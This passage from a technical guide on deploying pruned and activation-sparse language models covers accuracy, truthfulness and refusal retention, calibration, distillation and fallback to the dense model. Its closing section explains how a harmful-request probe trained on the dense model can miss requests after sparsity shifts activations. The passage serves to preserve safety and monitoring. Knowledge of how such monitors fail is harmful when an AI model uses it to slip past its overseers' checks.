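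Truthfulness seems to follow general performance more closely. von Rad and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two, and their models kept 89–97% of their truthfulness scores when half the weights were removed without a fixed pattern. Llama kept only 56% when pruned with Wanda in a 2:4 pattern. Szatkowski and colleagues saw a modest improvement on TruthfulQA when they removed a moderate share of activations from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

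### Choosing and monitoring a setting

A deployer should find the threshold for each behaviour that matters, including refusals, and keep sparsity below the lowest one. The safety margin depends partly on how precisely the tests can locate that threshold. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the 99% rule allows a drop of 0.7 points, but the standard error of the score is about 1.4 points. Using more questions and testing the sparse and dense models on the same ones both reduce this uncertainty.

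The margin should also be wider if the model will undergo other changes, such as quantization, because two kinds of compression that are each harmless alone may do damage when combined. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of a vision transformer's nodes with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned versions kept 50–55%, and the 90% pruned versions kept 1–2%.

Sparsity doesn't have to be the same across a model. Alanova and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.9% when they applied an 8:16 activation pattern throughout Llama-3.1-8B. Applying it only to the key, value, gate and down-projection matrices cut the loss to 3.6%, though the model then skips less computation.

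The first few layers matter most for refusals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that simulated errors in later layers had almost no effect on safety. Leaving the first four of Llama's 32 layers dense would lower TEAL's theoretical maximum speedup at 50% sparsity only from 1.87 to about 1.69 times. That is a small loss of speed if it preserves refusals, but a deployer would have to confirm that it does with real sparsity rather than simulated errors.

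Sparsity can also depend on the input. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that, when a prompt appears adversarial, preserves the parts of the model involved in refusals. At a pruning ratio of 30%, refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with an existing input-dependent method that used the same amount of computation. The new method can only help against attacks that it detects.

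If a pruned model falls short, the easiest fix to try is better calibration text. When von Rad and colleagues replaced general web text with maths and science questions, the GSM8K accuracy of a half-pruned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 36.9% to 55%. The new text included GSM8K problems, so the gain on unfamiliar maths may be smaller. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) goes further by pruning for a particular language or task. Its version of Llama3-8B averaged 38.9 on multilingual tests, compared with at most 15.5 for other methods.

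Brief retraining can recover more, but the kind of retraining matters. Zhang measured how far a pruned model's predicted probabilities were from the original's, where zero means identical. For the 70% pruned model, the distance was 0.72 after retraining on labelled images and 0.15 after distillation, which trains the pruned model to imitate the original. A deployer who wants to preserve the original's behaviour should therefore prefer distillation. The model's refusals should also be retested afterwards, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened them.

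The tests should resemble actual use. A chatbot should be tested on written answers of realistic length in every language it serves, and on harmful requests. After deployment, a deployer could track how many answers hit the length limit for each task and language, since this number rose sharply in Nguyen and colleagues' pruned models. They could also send a small random sample of requests to both the sparse and dense models and compare the answers. This would catch some failures that automatic monitoring misses, such as wrong facts in fluent text.

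### Going back to the dense model

Activation sparsity is easy to reverse because every weight stays in memory. Song and colleagues point out that a deployer can adjust it continuously while the model runs, whereas pruned weights remain unavailable even if they matter for a later input. A deployer who prunes a model can also keep the original, but this uses up the memory that pruning saved. Storing both the original Llama-2-7B and the compact half-pruned version described earlier, for example, would take 22.5 gigabytes.

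Turning off activation sparsity partway through an answer doesn't undo earlier errors. The sparse model produced both the text so far and the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to. The dense model has to start again to give the answer it would have given on its own.

Starting again with the dense model is practical only if it happens rarely. If the sparse model is 1.42 times as fast and the dense model has to redo 10% of its answers, the overall speedup falls to about 1.24 times. If the dense model has to redo more than about 30%, using it for everything would be faster. The system also needs a way to identify which answers to redo, which is easy for endless loops but difficult for confident factual errors.

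Before accepting the risk of a sudden drop from weight pruning, a deployer should check that pruning makes the model faster. Von Rad and colleagues found that removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, without restricting which ones, made it only 2% faster on an H100 and saved no memory with standard software. AWQ, a quantization method that stores weights in 4 bits, halved the memory in use and kept 87% of the model's reasoning score, compared with 40–48% for the pruned versions. But quantization also has risks. GPTQ, another 4-bit method, lowered the safety scores of both models in the study by 13–16%.

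### Do explanations of the dense model still hold?

An explanation of the dense model can help predict where pruning will do damage. For example, when Zhang restored the pruned weights in the dense model's circuit for alligators, the pruned model returned to its original accuracy on that class. Among 100 classes, those with larger circuits in the dense model tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with a correlation of about 0.4. The correlation held after Zhang accounted for six other known influences, including how uncertain the dense model was. A deployer could use circuit sizes to decide which classes to test most carefully.

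This doesn't show that the dense model's circuit still explains how the pruned model recognises alligators. In Frankle and Bau's image classifiers, for instance, many of the interpretable units stopped matching their original concept after pruning and retraining.

Some internal directions seem to change little with further pruning. Nguyen and colleagues derived their stopping vector separately from versions of a 7-billion-parameter model at 50% to 70% sparsity, and the vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.87. They compared only pruned versions with one another, so the result is little evidence of whether a direction found in the dense model would carry over to a pruned one.

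Activation sparsity may make a description of when a neuron fires inaccurate, because the neuron's inputs from earlier layers change slightly and the sparsity rule removes its weak activations. The weights don't change, so a description of what the neuron contributes to the residual stream remains accurate.

The risk of a sudden drop matters most for monitoring. A deployer might use a linear probe, trained on the dense model's activations, to detect harmful requests. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' experiments, the activations for harmful requests shifted towards those for harmless ones, so the probe could miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse. None of these studies tested such a probe. The deployer can test it by running labelled harmful and harmless requests through the sparse model, and should retrain it on the sparse model's activations if it misses more harmful requests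 than it did on the dense model.
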